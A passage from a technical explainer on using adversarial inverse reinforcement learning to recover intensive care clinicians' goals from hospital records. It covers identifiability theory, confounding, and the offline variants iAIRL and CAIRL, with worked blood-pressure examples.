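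Even with all these precautions, training may not reach the optimum that the derivation assumes. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, the updates may never converge, the generator may collapse onto a narrow set of behaviours, or both models may stop at a suboptimal point. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) adds that results are highly sensitive to training settings, which hinders reliable reward recovery. *Hybrid-AIRL* (2025) warns that a policy can do well under the learned f and badly under the true reward. Two runs on the same hospital records can therefore produce different versions of g, and a clinician who sees only one cannot tell which features would reappear in a second run.

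## What theory says can be recovered

Even if perfect training and unlimited records gave researchers the exact probability of every treatment in every state, they still might not be able to tell what the clinicians wanted, because different rewards can lead to identical decisions. Identifiability is the extent to which decisions determine the reward. Negative results about identifiability hold however much data a hospital collects, while positive results depend on assumptions about patients and clinicians, several of which are doubtful in intensive care.

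### One policy, many rewards

The basic ambiguity comes from shaping terms, which leave the best policy unchanged, as Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999. If each state s has a number Φ(s), called its potential, the shaped version of a reward r is

r̂(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

For example, suppose a patient's pressure is either low or normal and γ is 0.9. The true reward for a block is 0 if the pressure starts low and 1 if it starts normal. Low pressure has a potential of 0. The table shows the reward for each kind of block under four potentials for normal pressure, with the true reward in the top row.

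| Potential of normal pressure | Low to normal | Low to low | Normal to normal | Normal to low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0 | 0.8 | −1 |
| 10 | 9 | 0 | 0 | −9 |
| −2 | −1.8 | 0 | 1.2 | 3 |

With a potential of 2, raising a low pressure is worth 1.8 and keeping a normal one is worth 0.8, so the staff would seem to care more than twice as much about the first as about the second. With a potential of 10, keeping a normal pressure seems to be worth nothing. With a potential of −2, the staff seem to dislike raising the pressure and to welcome a fall.

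Yet the same care is best under all four rewards. For a patient who starts with low pressure, the return in every row is 9 if clinicians raise the pressure in the first block and keep it normal, and 8.1 if they wait one block first. In the last row, a policy could gain 3 by letting the pressure fall, but it would lose 1.8 by raising it again, and the net gain of 1.2 is less than the value of two blocks at normal pressure. The differences between the rows matter to a clinician who reads the reward as a description of practice, but an engineer training a policy for the same patients can ignore them.

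The ambiguity would be worse if clinicians always gave the best treatment. A reward of zero everywhere would then fit any records, since it makes every treatment equally good. Assuming that clinicians are optimal apart from random lapses rules this out, because under that model a zero reward predicts random treatment. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) restates a 2022 theorem by Skalse and colleagues that only two kinds of change to the reward leave a noisily optimal policy exactly as it was: shaping, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of a treatment without changing the average. For instance, if a drug works half the time, a reward of 1 whatever happens is equivalent to 2 for a response and 0 for none. A reward that fits the policy perfectly therefore also ranks all other policies correctly, as long as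 patients go on responding to treatment in the same way.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show how much freedom this leaves. Take any policy that gives every treatment some probability, and assign any long-run value v(s) to each state. They prove that exactly one reward fits both:

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (the average of v over the possible next states)

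A model with the AI Clinician's 750 states and 25 treatments has 18,750 unknown rewards, one for each pair of state and treatment. The policy supplies only 24 independent numbers per state, or 18,000 in all, because the treatment probabilities in each state sum to 1. The other 750 unknowns are the long-run values, one per state, and the records of one unit contain no information about them.

This matters for recovering the intensivist's unspoken wish to keep the vasopressor dose low. In the earlier example, clinicians give the drug 80% of the time, and it raises the pressure from 56 to 67. If both pressures have the same long-run value, the formula makes the reward for giving the drug 1.39 higher than the reward for withholding it, so the staff appear to like giving it for its own sake. If the long-run value of 67 is 3 higher than that of 56 and γ is 0.99, the difference becomes 1.39 − 2.97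 = −1.58, and the staff appear to dislike giving the drug but accept it for the higher pressure. Both rewards reproduce the 80% exactly. Cao and colleagues add that the older maximum entropy method in effect assumes equal long-run values, and so treats the decision-maker as short-sighted.

### AIRL's theorems

AIRL's solution is to forbid the reward from depending on the treatment. Fu and colleagues call a learned reward "disentangled" if it leads to the same best policy as the true reward even after the environment changes. In their example, action a leads from a starting state to state A, and action b leads to state B. The true reward is +1 for leaving A and −1 for leaving B. A shaped reward can give the same amounts one step earlier, with +1 for choosing a and −1 for choosing b, and a is the best choice under both rewards. If the two actions then swap effects, a policy trained on the true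 reward switches to b, while one trained on the shaped reward keeps choosing a and receives a true reward of −1 every time.

Theorem 5.1 of the AIRL paper assumes that the true and learned rewards depend only on the state and that the learned reward produces the right policy. If the environment also meets a "decomposability" condition, the learned reward equals the true one plus a constant and is disentangled, meaning that it still produces the right policy under any change in how patients respond. Conversely, Theorem 5.2 shows that a reward that is disentangled under every such change must depend only on the state. This theorem also assumes that the true reward depends only on the state, because a true reward that depended on treatments would trivially be disentangled too. A further theorem shows that if each action has only one possible result and training reaches its optimum, g in AIRL's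 discriminator equals the true reward plus a constant and h equals the long-run value plus a constant.

The proof shows the purpose of the decomposability condition. The learned reward can differ from the true one only by a shaping term, which is γ times the average potential of the next state, minus the potential of the current state. Since neither reward depends on the treatment, the shaping term cannot depend on it either, so all the treatments available in a state must lead to the same average potential. If each treatment leads to one certain next state, all the states reachable in one step from the same state must have equal potentials.

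Fu and colleagues call two states linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. If A is linked to B and B to C, then A is also linked to C. Decomposability requires every state to be linked to every other. All states then have the same potential, so the shaping term is constant.

### Whether patients meet the conditions

A model built from vital signs probably passes the linking test. If a patient can stay in the same state from one block to the next, that state links to every state that can follow it, and chains of these links quickly extend to other states.

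Adding a clock to the state breaks the condition. Suppose each block lasts twelve hours and the state includes whether it is day or night, so that day and night states always alternate. Using a method from Cao and colleagues, a researcher could add 1 to the reward of every day state and subtract 1/γ from that of every night state without changing any decision. A reader of the new reward might conclude that the staff cared less about patients at night. Including hours since admission causes the same problem, because states in the third block follow only states in the second. Yet a researcher might well include them to capture some of the patient's history.

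The proof needs potentials to be equal, but when responses to treatment are uncertain, it shows only that their averages are equal. For example, one drug might lead to states with potentials of 0, 1 and 2, each a third of the time, and another always to a state with a potential of 1. Both average 1, although the potentials differ. Cao and colleagues point out that, on some readings, Fu and colleagues' condition is not enough here, and they correct it. Decomposability is enough if every treatment has one certain result, or if each state has as many treatments with independent effects as it has possible next states. With 25 treatments, the second condition would not hold for a patient who could move to any of 40 clusters within four hours.

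They also give an exact criterion for state-only rewards, which can hold even then. It concerns ways of scoring the states so that, in every state, all treatments have the same average next score. If the only such scorings give every state the same score, the decisions determine a state-only reward up to a constant. This requires treatments to differ in their effects. Cao and colleagues warn that when this kind of condition nearly fails, small errors in the estimated policy or transitions can badly distort the recovered reward. This is a concern when neighbouring vasopressor levels have almost the same effect.

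Even where the criterion holds, AIRL may not recover the reward, because its f depends on the patient's response to a drug and the ideal f does not. Real and simulated patients in the same state who receive the same drug should have the same chance of responding, so the response gives no information about who chose the drug. Training can therefore only approximate the ideal f, and the theorem about g and h no longer applies.

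The state-only assumption fails most clearly, because a reward that depends only on the patient's state can't include a preference for keeping the vasopressor dose low. Suppose clinicians value a pressure of 67 over one of 56 by 3 units of reward and assign a penalty of 1.58 to giving the drug. A state-only fit accounts for the 80% by reducing the value of reaching 67 from 3 to 1.40. Clinicians would then appear to be indifferent to giving the drug and to value the higher pressure about half as much as they do.

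Putting the dose into the state avoids this but creates many more states, most of them rare. Cao and colleagues also provide a way to check the assumption that the reward depends only on the state. Such a reward exists only if a single set of 750 long-run values accounts for all 18,000 treatment preferences, which would be very unlikely if the assumption were false. If no set does, they suggest a least-squares solution, which keeps the reward's dependence on treatment small.

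### Is decomposability too strict?

Some researchers consider decomposability too strict and too hard to verify. Zhang and colleagues propose requiring instead that P − I have rank one less than the number of states, where P contains the probabilities of moving between states under the expert's policy and I is the identity matrix. In a related paper, *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) argue that large environments almost always meet this requirement. They drew transition probabilities at random for 900 and 2,500 states and found that P − I had exactly one singular value of zero, as the condition requires, with the rest near 1. They conclude that when AIRL's rewards transfer badly, the cause is the training algorithm.

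This argument is hard to apply to hospitals. Random draws allow almost any state to follow any other, but over four hours most patients move to a similar state. Discharge and death are a bigger obstacle. If the model includes both as states that patients never leave, P − I has two rows of zeros and always fails the rank condition. Zhang and colleagues give an example with this structure, in which a middle state can lead to either of two permanent ones. The example satisfies decomposability but fails the rank condition, and they infer that AIRL cannot recover its reward.

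The same example is solvable by Cao and colleagues' criterion if the middle state offers three treatments with independent effects on the odds. The rank condition can also hold when clinicians' choices give no information about which states they prefer. For example, if two drugs have identical effects and any state can follow any other, decomposability and the rank condition both hold, but choices between the drugs give no such information. Cao and colleagues' criterion is the better guide because P averages over treatments and so discards the differences between them, which are the only evidence about what clinicians want.

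### Several experts, several hospitals

If one unit's decisions leave the reward ambiguous, decisions made under other conditions may resolve the ambiguity. For example, staff who use a vasopressor less where it works less well are probably choosing it for its effect, while staff who use it just as much there may be following a habit.

A known deadline can provide the contrast needed to recover the reward. Cao and colleagues recount that in 2021 Kim and colleagues considered a decision-maker who knows when the task will end and whose reward does not change over time. Early decisions reflect both immediate and future rewards, but the final decision reflects only the immediate reward and any reward for the ending, called the terminal reward. Comparing early and final decisions can determine the reward up to a constant. Kim and colleagues assumed that the outcome of each action is certain and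 that there is no terminal reward. Cao and colleagues extended the proof to uncertain outcomes and a known terminal reward. Intensive care stays fit this setting poorly because they end at unpredictable times and treatment affects when they end.

Cao and colleagues prove that a reward can also be recovered up to a constant from two experts who share it but discount the future differently, if their discount factors are known. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) studies the case where they are unknown, as they are for intensivists. In a toy problem with two experts, every pair of discount factors on a fine grid had a reward that reproduced both policies, and about 40% of those rewards generalised poorly to new tasks.

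A multi-hospital study most closely resembles the case of two experts who have the same reward but act in different environments. Cao and colleagues prove that the reward can also be recovered in this case, and *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates the requirement in a form that is easier to check. But both results assume perfect knowledge of each expert's policy. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) show how much this assumption matters with an example that is easy to adapt to blood pressure management.

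Both experts want normal pressure. In one environment, the pressure has a 75% chance of being low in the next block, whatever the expert does. In the other, the chance is 25%, except that one treatment makes low pressure slightly more likely to persist. The formal requirement holds however slight that effect is. Yet a reward that favours low pressure, the opposite of the true reward, fits the first expert perfectly and the second almost perfectly. Nobody could tell the two rewards apart from a finite set of records. In a third environment, where treatment decides whether a normal pressure stays normal, a policy trained on the opposite reward earns about 4.8 less than the best possible return, with each block at normal pressure earning 1.

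Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore measure how much two environments differ, instead of using the earlier work's yes-or-no test. They prove that a reward learned in two sufficiently different environments transfers to any other environment. A reward learned from one expert transfers to environments that differ slightly from the original, which may be the more useful guarantee for a hospital whose patients are much like Boston's.

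Several hospitals could serve as several environments only if their clinicians shared a reward while their patients responded differently to treatment. In practice, patients probably tend to respond similarly while clinicians' rewards differ. Norepinephrine, for example, narrows blood vessels in much the same way everywhere, but local rules about when to start it vary. A hospital with far fewer staff and machines would provide more contrast between environments, but its clinicians might also weigh risks differently.

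A better source of data might be a single team that treats patients before and after a new drug arrives, or patients with and without kidney failure, whose bodies handle fluid differently. Researchers would still have to assume that the team wanted the same things for both groups. They could partly test this assumption by checking whether a single reward fits both sets of decisions. If none does, either the goals differ or the model of the clinicians is wrong.

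Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the researcher choose the environment in which to observe the expert next. Their algorithm tries each available environment and picks the one whose demonstrations should reveal most about the poorly known parts of the reward. It learned equally transferable rewards from as few as a fifth of the demonstrations that competing methods needed. The method is intended for robotics laboratories and driving simulators, where the environment is easy to change. Researchers cannot change patients' physiology in this way, but a training centre could ask intensivists to treat simulated patients who respond differently to the same drug.

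### If the model of the clinician is wrong

Every positive result so far assumes that clinicians are optimal apart from random error. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, the rule that turns the reward into behaviour, and observe that any reward can explain any behaviour given a suitable planner. An intensivist who gives vasopressors for low blood pressure may want normal pressure and be good at achieving it. The same records would fit an intensivist who wants low pressure but always chooses the least effective way to achieve it, or one who has no preferences and acts from habit.

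Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and planner together. The habit explanation is among the shortest because it needs little beyond a description of the behaviour itself. For any believable account of someone's goals and abilities, an account that reverses both is about equally short. Watching the person in more environments does not necessarily help either. Researchers have to make an assumption about how competent people are, and they cannot get it from observing behaviour.

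This is less worrying in medicine than it sounds, because intensivists' training, guidelines and own explanations provide evidence from outside the records. That evidence rules out absurd rewards, such as one that implies intensivists are trying to lower blood pressure and failing. It doesn't settle finer questions, such as whether a vasopressor was given late because the clinician was cautious about the drug or because the intravenous line for it wasn't ready.

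Skalse and Abate measure the error in a learned reward on a scale where zero means that the learned reward ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. They conclude that very mild errors in the model of the decision-maker, here the clinician, can lead to very large errors in the reward.

One way this can happen is through the logarithm in AIRL's f. Suppose clinicians withhold treatment from one severely ill patient in 10,000, but a few miscoded doses make the rate look like one in 1,000. Then f for withholding rises by 2.3, which is more than the 1.39 difference in f between a choice clinicians make 80% of the time and one they make 20% of the time.

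The choice of discount factor can distort the recovered reward just as badly. Suppose that expecting a harm eighteen blocks later lowers the log-odds that clinicians give fluid by 1. A researcher who assumes a γ of 0.99 will give the harm a weight of 1.2, while one who assumes 0.9 will give it 6.7.

People also depart from the standard model in known ways. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that people are often sensitive to risk and often discount in a way that is closer to hyperbolic than to the exponential form Σγᵗrₜ. They also cite work by Freedman and colleagues showing that the results can be catastrophic when a researcher is wrong about which options a person had. If the pharmacy has run out of a drug, the chart records a dose of zero, and an algorithm will treat it as a choice. Leaving out facts that the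 clinician knew causes similar errors. Chan and colleagues, whom Skalse and Abate also cite, found in experiments that the error in the reward can shrink as the model of the person improves.

Villin and colleagues report that, with their own method, if the expert falls somewhat short of the best policy, the error on transfer grows only in proportion to the shortfall. However, they assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features the researcher already knows.

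### Asking less of the reward

Some questions have the same answer under every reward that fits the records. In the blood pressure table, raising a low pressure immediately is worth 0.9 more than waiting one block, whichever row is right. But we cannot tell from the table whether the staff care more about raising pressure or about keeping it normal.

*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes keeping the whole set of rewards that fit the data, specifying what the reward will be used for, and choosing the answer that does least badly under the worst reward in the set. The method also calculates how bad that worst case is, so a user can decide whether the answer is safe to act on. Most existing methods pick one reward from the set more or less arbitrarily and treat it as true.

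Researchers can also shrink the set of possible rewards by allowing only simple ones. For example, a reward might have only two weights, one favoring normal pressure and one penalizing vasopressor dose. It has no term for a rise in pressure, which rules out most shaped versions of it. Some ambiguity can remain. If each unit of the drug helped every patient equally, increasing both weights could leave the decisions unchanged. But the drug helps some patients more than others, and how its use varies between them is evidence about both weights.

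A reward with only two weights is bound to be wrong in places, but it can still be useful. The weights have to account for thousands of treatment frequencies, so a bad fit will be obvious, and an intensivist can read them and object. The main danger is a missing goal. If clinicians also act on urine output and the reward leaves it out, the weight on pressure may partly reflect their concern for urine output. The fit may still look good, and it could take an intensivist reading the list of goals to notice the omission.

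## Adapting the method to fixed hospital records

In each round of AIRL's training, the generator chooses actions and a program records what follows. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* calls AIRL "fundamentally an online method" because every discriminator update needs new decisions from the current generator. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) reports that GAIL can learn simulated robotics tasks from as few as 200 recorded steps, but that its generator may need up to 25 million steps of practice. If each step were half an hour of intensive care, that would be about 1,400 years of care. The paper's own method reuses earlier practice steps and needs about a tenth as many, which would still mean about 140 years of trying out treatments on patients.

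Two groups have adapted AIRL to the batch setting, where researchers have only existing records and cannot try out treatments. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez call their version iAIRL, for interpretable AIRL. Chang, Adam and colleagues (2021) introduce CAIRL, for counterfactual AIRL, in *Extracting Expert's Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling*. The name refers to the method's estimates of how patients would have responded to treatments they did not receive.

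| Part of the method | iAIRL | CAIRL |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a block | 30 minutes | 2 hours |
| Source of simulated next states | Records of similar patients | Recurrent neural network |
| Length of a simulation | Many blocks | One block |
| Link to the clinicians' policy | Generator starts as a clone | Penalty for leaving the clone, faded out |
| Discriminator's loss | Wasserstein, with clipped weights | Cross-entropy, with softened labels and noisy inputs |
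| Reward model | Decision tree on 5 measurements | One curve for each of 29 measurements |

### Replacing the patient with a model

Both methods need a transition model to predict what follows a treatment. In iAIRL, this model is a lookup. Given a patient's state and a treatment, the program finds the k most similar recorded states in which clinicians gave that treatment, and uses the state that followed one of them. It repeats the lookup from that new state, so a simulated stay combines the records of many patients.

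Every state in such a stay really occurred, which protects against impossible values. But the result depends on how similarity is measured. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez put all their measurements on a common scale, and if each then counts equally, a difference in magnesium matters as much as a difference in blood pressure. The lookup also works less well for unusual decisions. When it finds too few neighbours, the program either searches more widely or uses patients who received the nearest available treatment. For example, if the generator withholds vasopressors from a patient with a mean pressure of 40, almost every similar patient will have received the drug. The program may then use the next state of someone on a low dose, so that the simulated patient improves without treatment.

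CAIRL's transition model is a gated recurrent unit, a neural network that processes the history block by block and carries a summary forward, so it can distinguish a rising pressure from a falling one. To train it, Chang and colleagues must account for sicker patients receiving more treatment. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients are severely ill, and clinicians give a drug to 160 of them and to 40 of the other 800. Then 80% of treated patients are severely ill, compared with 5% of untreated ones, and a model that ignores this difference will attribute the treated patients' worse outcomes to the drug.

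Their remedy is inverse propensity weighting. Each example gets the weight

w = P(a) / π_E(a | h)

where P(a) is how often clinicians give the treatment overall and π_E(a | h) is how often they give it to patients with history h. Here the overall rate is 20%. A treated severe case counts as 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 of a patient, and a treated mild case as 0.2/0.05 = 4. After weighting, 20% of both the treated and the untreated groups are severely ill.

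An accurate regression on the full history would not need weights, but the network is only approximate. The weights place more emphasis in training on treatments that clinicians rarely gave to a particular kind of patient, which a generator may choose. They also add noise. If clinicians give such a patient the drug only once in 1,000 times, that one case counts as 200 patients, and so does any charting error in it.

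CAIRL also relies less on its model. The generator picks a treatment for a patient at some recorded moment, the network predicts the next block, and the simulation stops, so errors cannot build up over a stay. When the generator picks the treatment that the clinician gave, its update uses the recorded next state instead of a prediction. The remaining simulated steps count half as much as real ones. Since real and simulated steps start from the same recorded states, this design removes the extra term in f that arises when the two sets of patients visit states at different rates. However, CAIRL never simulates the effect of several unusual decisions in a row by the generator.

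### When the discriminator detects the simulator

In CAIRL, the clinicians' steps end in a measured state, while the generator's steps end in a predicted one. If measured and predicted states differ, the discriminator can tell them apart without learning anything about treatment, and the difference will end up in the reward. For example, a network trained to keep its average error small tends to predict middling values. Extreme pressures, such as 45 and 110, would then be more common among the real next states, and the reward might favour both. Chang and colleagues found that a loss less sensitive to large errors gave more varied predictions, which should reduce this problem. The lookup in iAIRL is less prone to the problem because its next states are real measurements.

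Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Discriminator-Guided Model-Based Offline Imitation Learning*, use the same effect. Their discriminator scores whether a simulated step is realistic and whether the decision looks expert, and its output guides both the policy and the transition model. In their tests on a simulated hopping robot with 20,000 recorded steps, adding model-generated steps often helped behaviour cloning, but the result depended heavily on the quality of the transition model and of the policy that generated the steps. One discriminator can do both jobs when only a policy is needed, but AIRL is also meant to recover a reward, and a reward that mixes realism with clinical goals would be misleading.

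A transition model can also correct a fault in AIRL itself, which is that f depends on how each patient happens to respond. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* describes a version that replaces h(s′) with its average over the next states the model predicts. *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping* (2024) takes a similar approach and bounds how much performance the policy can lose through errors in the transition model. The lecture note warns that averaging alone does not identify the right reward, because treatments must still differ enough in their effects. Neither iAIRL nor CAIRL averages in this way.

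### Three causal assumptions

Chang and colleagues state three assumptions under which one can infer from records what a different treatment would have done. iAIRL's lookup also relies on these assumptions to make its simulated patients respond as real ones would.

Consistency means that the outcome recorded after a treatment is the outcome that treatment produces. This requires each treatment label to refer to a single version of the treatment. CAIRL has four levels for each drug (none, low, medium and high), so a medium dose spread over two hours and the same amount given in the last ten minutes get the same label, though their effects by the end of the block may differ.

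Overlap means that clinicians have some chance of giving every treatment to every kind of patient. Chang and colleagues note that some randomness in clinicians' decisions would satisfy this condition. For a patient with a pressure of 40, the chance of no treatment may be above zero but too small for the records to contain any examples. The lookup then uses records of patients who received a different treatment, and the network extrapolates.

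The third assumption, no hidden confounders, means that the records include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Hospital records never do, and a single missing bedside sign can cause serious error.

Suppose 100 patients have identical charts, with a mean arterial pressure of 60. Seventy of them have mottled skin, a sign of poor circulation that clinicians can see but that is missing from the dataset. Clinicians give a vasopressor to 63 of these 70 patients and to 3 of the other 30. Without the drug, the next pressure would be 50 in mottled patients and 66 in the others. The drug raises that pressure by 10 in both groups.

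| | Mottled skin | Normal skin | Average next pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given the drug | 63 patients, 60 mm Hg | 3 patients, 76 mm Hg | 60.7 |
| Not given the drug | 7 patients, 50 mm Hg | 27 patients, 66 mm Hg | 62.7 |

A model fitted to these charts will predict that the drug lowers pressure by 2. Propensity weights cannot correct this error because they depend only on the chart, which is the same for everyone. Records from a larger hospital would lead to the same error, with a narrower confidence interval.

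The mistake then passes into the reward. Clinicians gave the drug to 66 of the 100 patients, so a reward based on the next pressure can explain their choice only by rating 60.7 above 62.7, which makes them seem to want lower blood pressure. An intensivist would notice this reversal, but milder confounding is harder to spot. If the model finds only half of the drug's true effect, the reward has to assign twice as much value to each extra mm Hg to explain the same prescribing. Staff notes may include some of the missing signs, and adding them to the state would help, but researchers cannot tell from the records alone whether anything important is still missing.

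### Starting from the clinicians' policy

A transition model is most reliable for treatments that clinicians often gave. An untrained generator picks treatments almost at random, so its first simulated patients would be the least realistic. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez therefore train a policy by behaviour cloning and use it as the initial generator. This "warm start" also reduces the number of training rounds. It does not constrain the generator during later training, so a faulty early reward can still lead the generator to cases the records do not cover.

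CAIRL adds a penalty for moving away from the cloned policy. The penalty is a multiple λ of the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

λ × Σₐ π(a | s) log(π(a | s) / π_clone(a | s))

Suppose there are two treatments and clinicians give one of them 0.1% of the time. A generator that gives it 10% of the time has a divergence of 0.37. If clinicians instead give it 10% of the time and the generator never does, the divergence is 0.11. The penalty discourages unusual treatments more than it discourages dropping familiar ones, which makes sense when the data contain few examples of unusual treatments. Chang and colleagues found this penalty crucial. In the hospital study, λ starts at 10 and falls steadily to zero by the middle of training.

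But the cloning weakens the evidence for the reward. If the generator resembles the clinicians at the end of training, the resemblance may come from the reward or from the cloning. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty and early stopping could by themselves produce a good match. Fading out the penalty helps, because the reward then has to keep the generator close to the clinicians' behavior for the second half of training. However, a policy can also stay near its starting point for a while because it learns slowly.

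### The Wasserstein loss

Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez saw some signs of unstable training with the usual discriminator loss and replaced it with the one from *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017). The usual loss is related to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which stays constant when real and simulated data do not overlap, however far apart they are. The new loss is based on the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance by which the values in one set must move to turn it into the other. Suppose every real patient has a pressure of 70 and every simulated one has 60. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is log 2, about 0.69, and the Wasserstein distance is 10. If the simulated pressures fall to 50, the divergence is still log 2, but the Wasserstein distance rises to 20.

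It can also be computed by training a network, called a critic, to give each example a score u:

W = the largest possible value of (average u over real data − average u over simulated data)

The critic's score must not change by more than 1 per unit of distance, because otherwise the critic could increase the difference forever. Arjovsky and colleagues impose this limit, up to a scaling factor, by weight clipping. After each update, they reset any network weight outside a small range, such as −0.01 to 0.01, to the nearest end of the range. The critic's slope does not flatten out as an ordinary discriminator's can, so they recommend training the critic close to its optimum before each generator update.

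Clipping is the weak part, and Arjovsky and colleagues themselves call it "a clearly terrible way to enforce a Lipschitz constraint" (the limit on slope). If the clipping range is wide, the critic takes a long time to train, and if it is narrow, the training signal can vanish in a deep network. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) shows that clipped critics learn very simple functions that miss much of the structure in the data, and proposes a penalty on the critic's slope instead. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) repeats the criticism that clipping reduces what a network can represent, though it takes little computation.

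Clipping simplifies a clinical reward without regard to medicine. In iAIRL's decision tree, the final weights are the rewards for different patient conditions. If clipping also applies to those weights, no reward can go beyond the limit, and a grave condition may get the same reward as a less serious one.

### Whether the recovery argument survives

AIRL's argument for recovering a reward depends on cross-entropy, because the D that minimises this loss reveals how often clinicians choose each treatment. iAIRL trains D with the Wasserstein loss instead and then gives the generator the usual AIRL reward, log D − log(1 − D). An ordinary critic's score can be any number, but this reward exists only if D is between 0 and 1. Suppose D keeps AIRL's form. In the earlier vasopressor example, where clinicians give the drug 80% of the time and the generator gives it 50% of the time, the Wasserstein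 objective is then

(0.8 − 0.5) × D(give) + (0.2 − 0.5) × D(withhold) = 0.3 × (D(give) − D(withhold))

This quantity increases as D(give) approaches 1 and D(withhold) approaches 0, and only the clipping limits it. If clinicians gave the drug 60% of the time, the multiplier would be 0.1, but D would still move towards the same extremes. So D shows which choice the clinicians make more often than the generator, but no longer shows how much more often.

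Once the generator matches the clinicians, the multiplier is zero and every D gives the same Wasserstein loss. The loss therefore doesn't constrain f, whereas cross-entropy would still require exp(f) to equal π_E. Since f = log π_E need not hold, the proof by Fu and colleagues about g and h no longer applies.

A weaker argument still holds. If training converges to a generator that matches the clinicians, and that generator is also the best policy for f with the entropy bonus counted once, then f is a reward that explains the clinicians' decisions. Removing the shaping term leaves the best policy unchanged, so g explains them too. Fu and colleagues' Theorem 5.1 does not depend on how the reward was found, so g still equals the true reward plus a constant under the theorem's conditions, as corrected by Cao and colleagues. The update is also reasonable, because it still raises f for actions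 that clinicians take more often than the generator does.

This argument requires training to converge, whereas cross-entropy gives the discriminator a definite target at every stage. Clipping may prevent convergence. To make a generator give a drug 80% of the time, f must produce a gap of 1.39 in Q, which a tightly clipped network may be unable to do. If the warm start makes the generator a near-perfect clone, the Wasserstein objective is also close to zero for every D, and the clearest differences left for the Wasserstein discriminator to learn may be the transition model's errors. A cross-entropy discriminator can learn f = log π_E immediately from the same start.

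CAIRL's stabilising techniques depart much less from the theory. The first, one-sided label smoothing, trains the discriminator to output slightly less than 1 for the clinicians' decisions. Chang and colleagues tried reductions of up to 0.01. With a target of 0.99, the best discriminator outputs D = 0.99 × ρ_E / (ρ_E + ρ_π). This is never more than 0.99, so the generator's reward for a single step cannot exceed log(0.99/0.01), about 4.6. When the generator matches the clinicians, D is 0.495 instead of 0.5, which shifts f by −0.02 everywhere and leaves the comparison between treatments unchanged.

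The second technique adds random noise to the measurements of real and simulated patients before they reach the discriminator. The noise hides small differences between measured and predicted values, so the discriminator has to rely on larger ones. It also hides small differences that matter clinically, so the noise shrinks as training goes on.

### Rewards that a clinician can read

An intensivist cannot usefully check a reward in the form of an ordinary neural network, so both methods restrict g. iAIRL's design is based on interviews in which intensivists tended to describe measurements in categories, such as acceptable or worrying blood pressure. Its neural decision tree divides each measurement into a fixed number of ranges and gives a separate reward to each combination of ranges, called a cell. The tree slightly blurs the boundaries between ranges so that ordinary neural-network training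 can adjust them together with the rewards.

Dividing each of five measurements (mean pressure, heart rate, urine output, creatinine and lactate) into three ranges gives 3⁵ = 243 cells. Using all 18 of the study's clinical measurements would give 3¹⁸, or about 387 million. Even 243 cell rewards are a lot to read, so Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez add a penalty proportional to the sum of their absolute values, which pushes most of them towards zero. A cell's reward may be near zero because clinicians are indifferent to that condition or because too few patients were in it for the data to outweigh the penalty.

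The tree can represent interactions, for example that a high lactate matters more when blood pressure is low. But the reward barely changes when a measurement improves without crossing a boundary. If the boundary is at 60, raising blood pressure from 45 to 55 has almost no effect.

CAIRL uses a generalised additive model, which adds up one curve per measurement:

g(x) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₂₉(x₂₉)

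A clinician can read each curve as a graph, with the measurement along the bottom and its contribution to the reward up the side. Unlike a straight line, a curve can rise and then fall, so it can give a higher reward to temperatures between 36 and 38 degrees. If each curve had only three levels, 29 measurements would need 87 numbers, while a tree would need about 69 trillion cells. The model has no interactions, however, so a low urine output lowers the reward by the same amount at a pressure of 50 as at 90.

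The curves are less trustworthy than they look when measurements are related. Mean pressure is roughly one third of systolic pressure plus two thirds of diastolic pressure, and CAIRL includes all three. Making the curve for mean pressure steeper and the other two shallower to compensate would leave their sum almost unchanged. A reader could then conclude that clinicians value a high mean pressure and dislike a high systolic pressure, although neither curve means much without the others.

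CAIRL also scores the next state instead of the current one. Chang and colleagues argue that this is closer to how doctors think, since they treat patients to bring about a future condition. The change is small in theory. Over a stay with no discounting, the current-state version adds up r(s₀) to r(s_{T−1}), and the next-state version adds up r(s₁) to r(s_T). No treatment can alter s₀, so the only difference that affects decisions is credit for the final state. The change may still help the generator learn, because the reward for a treatment arrives at once. CAIRL came closer than ordinary AIRL to the true reward in most of Chang and colleagues' simulations.

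Readable rewards can still leave out the unstated goals that motivated the work, such as keeping the vasopressor dose low or ensuring the patient survives the stay. iAIRL's reward takes neither dose nor survival as an input. Neither does CAIRL's, although its generator receives past doses. These goals can appear in the rewards only through their effects on the measurements. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez also accept that other readable rewards might fit the same decisions, and offer theirs as a starting point for clinicians to criticise.

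### Time blocks and missing measurements

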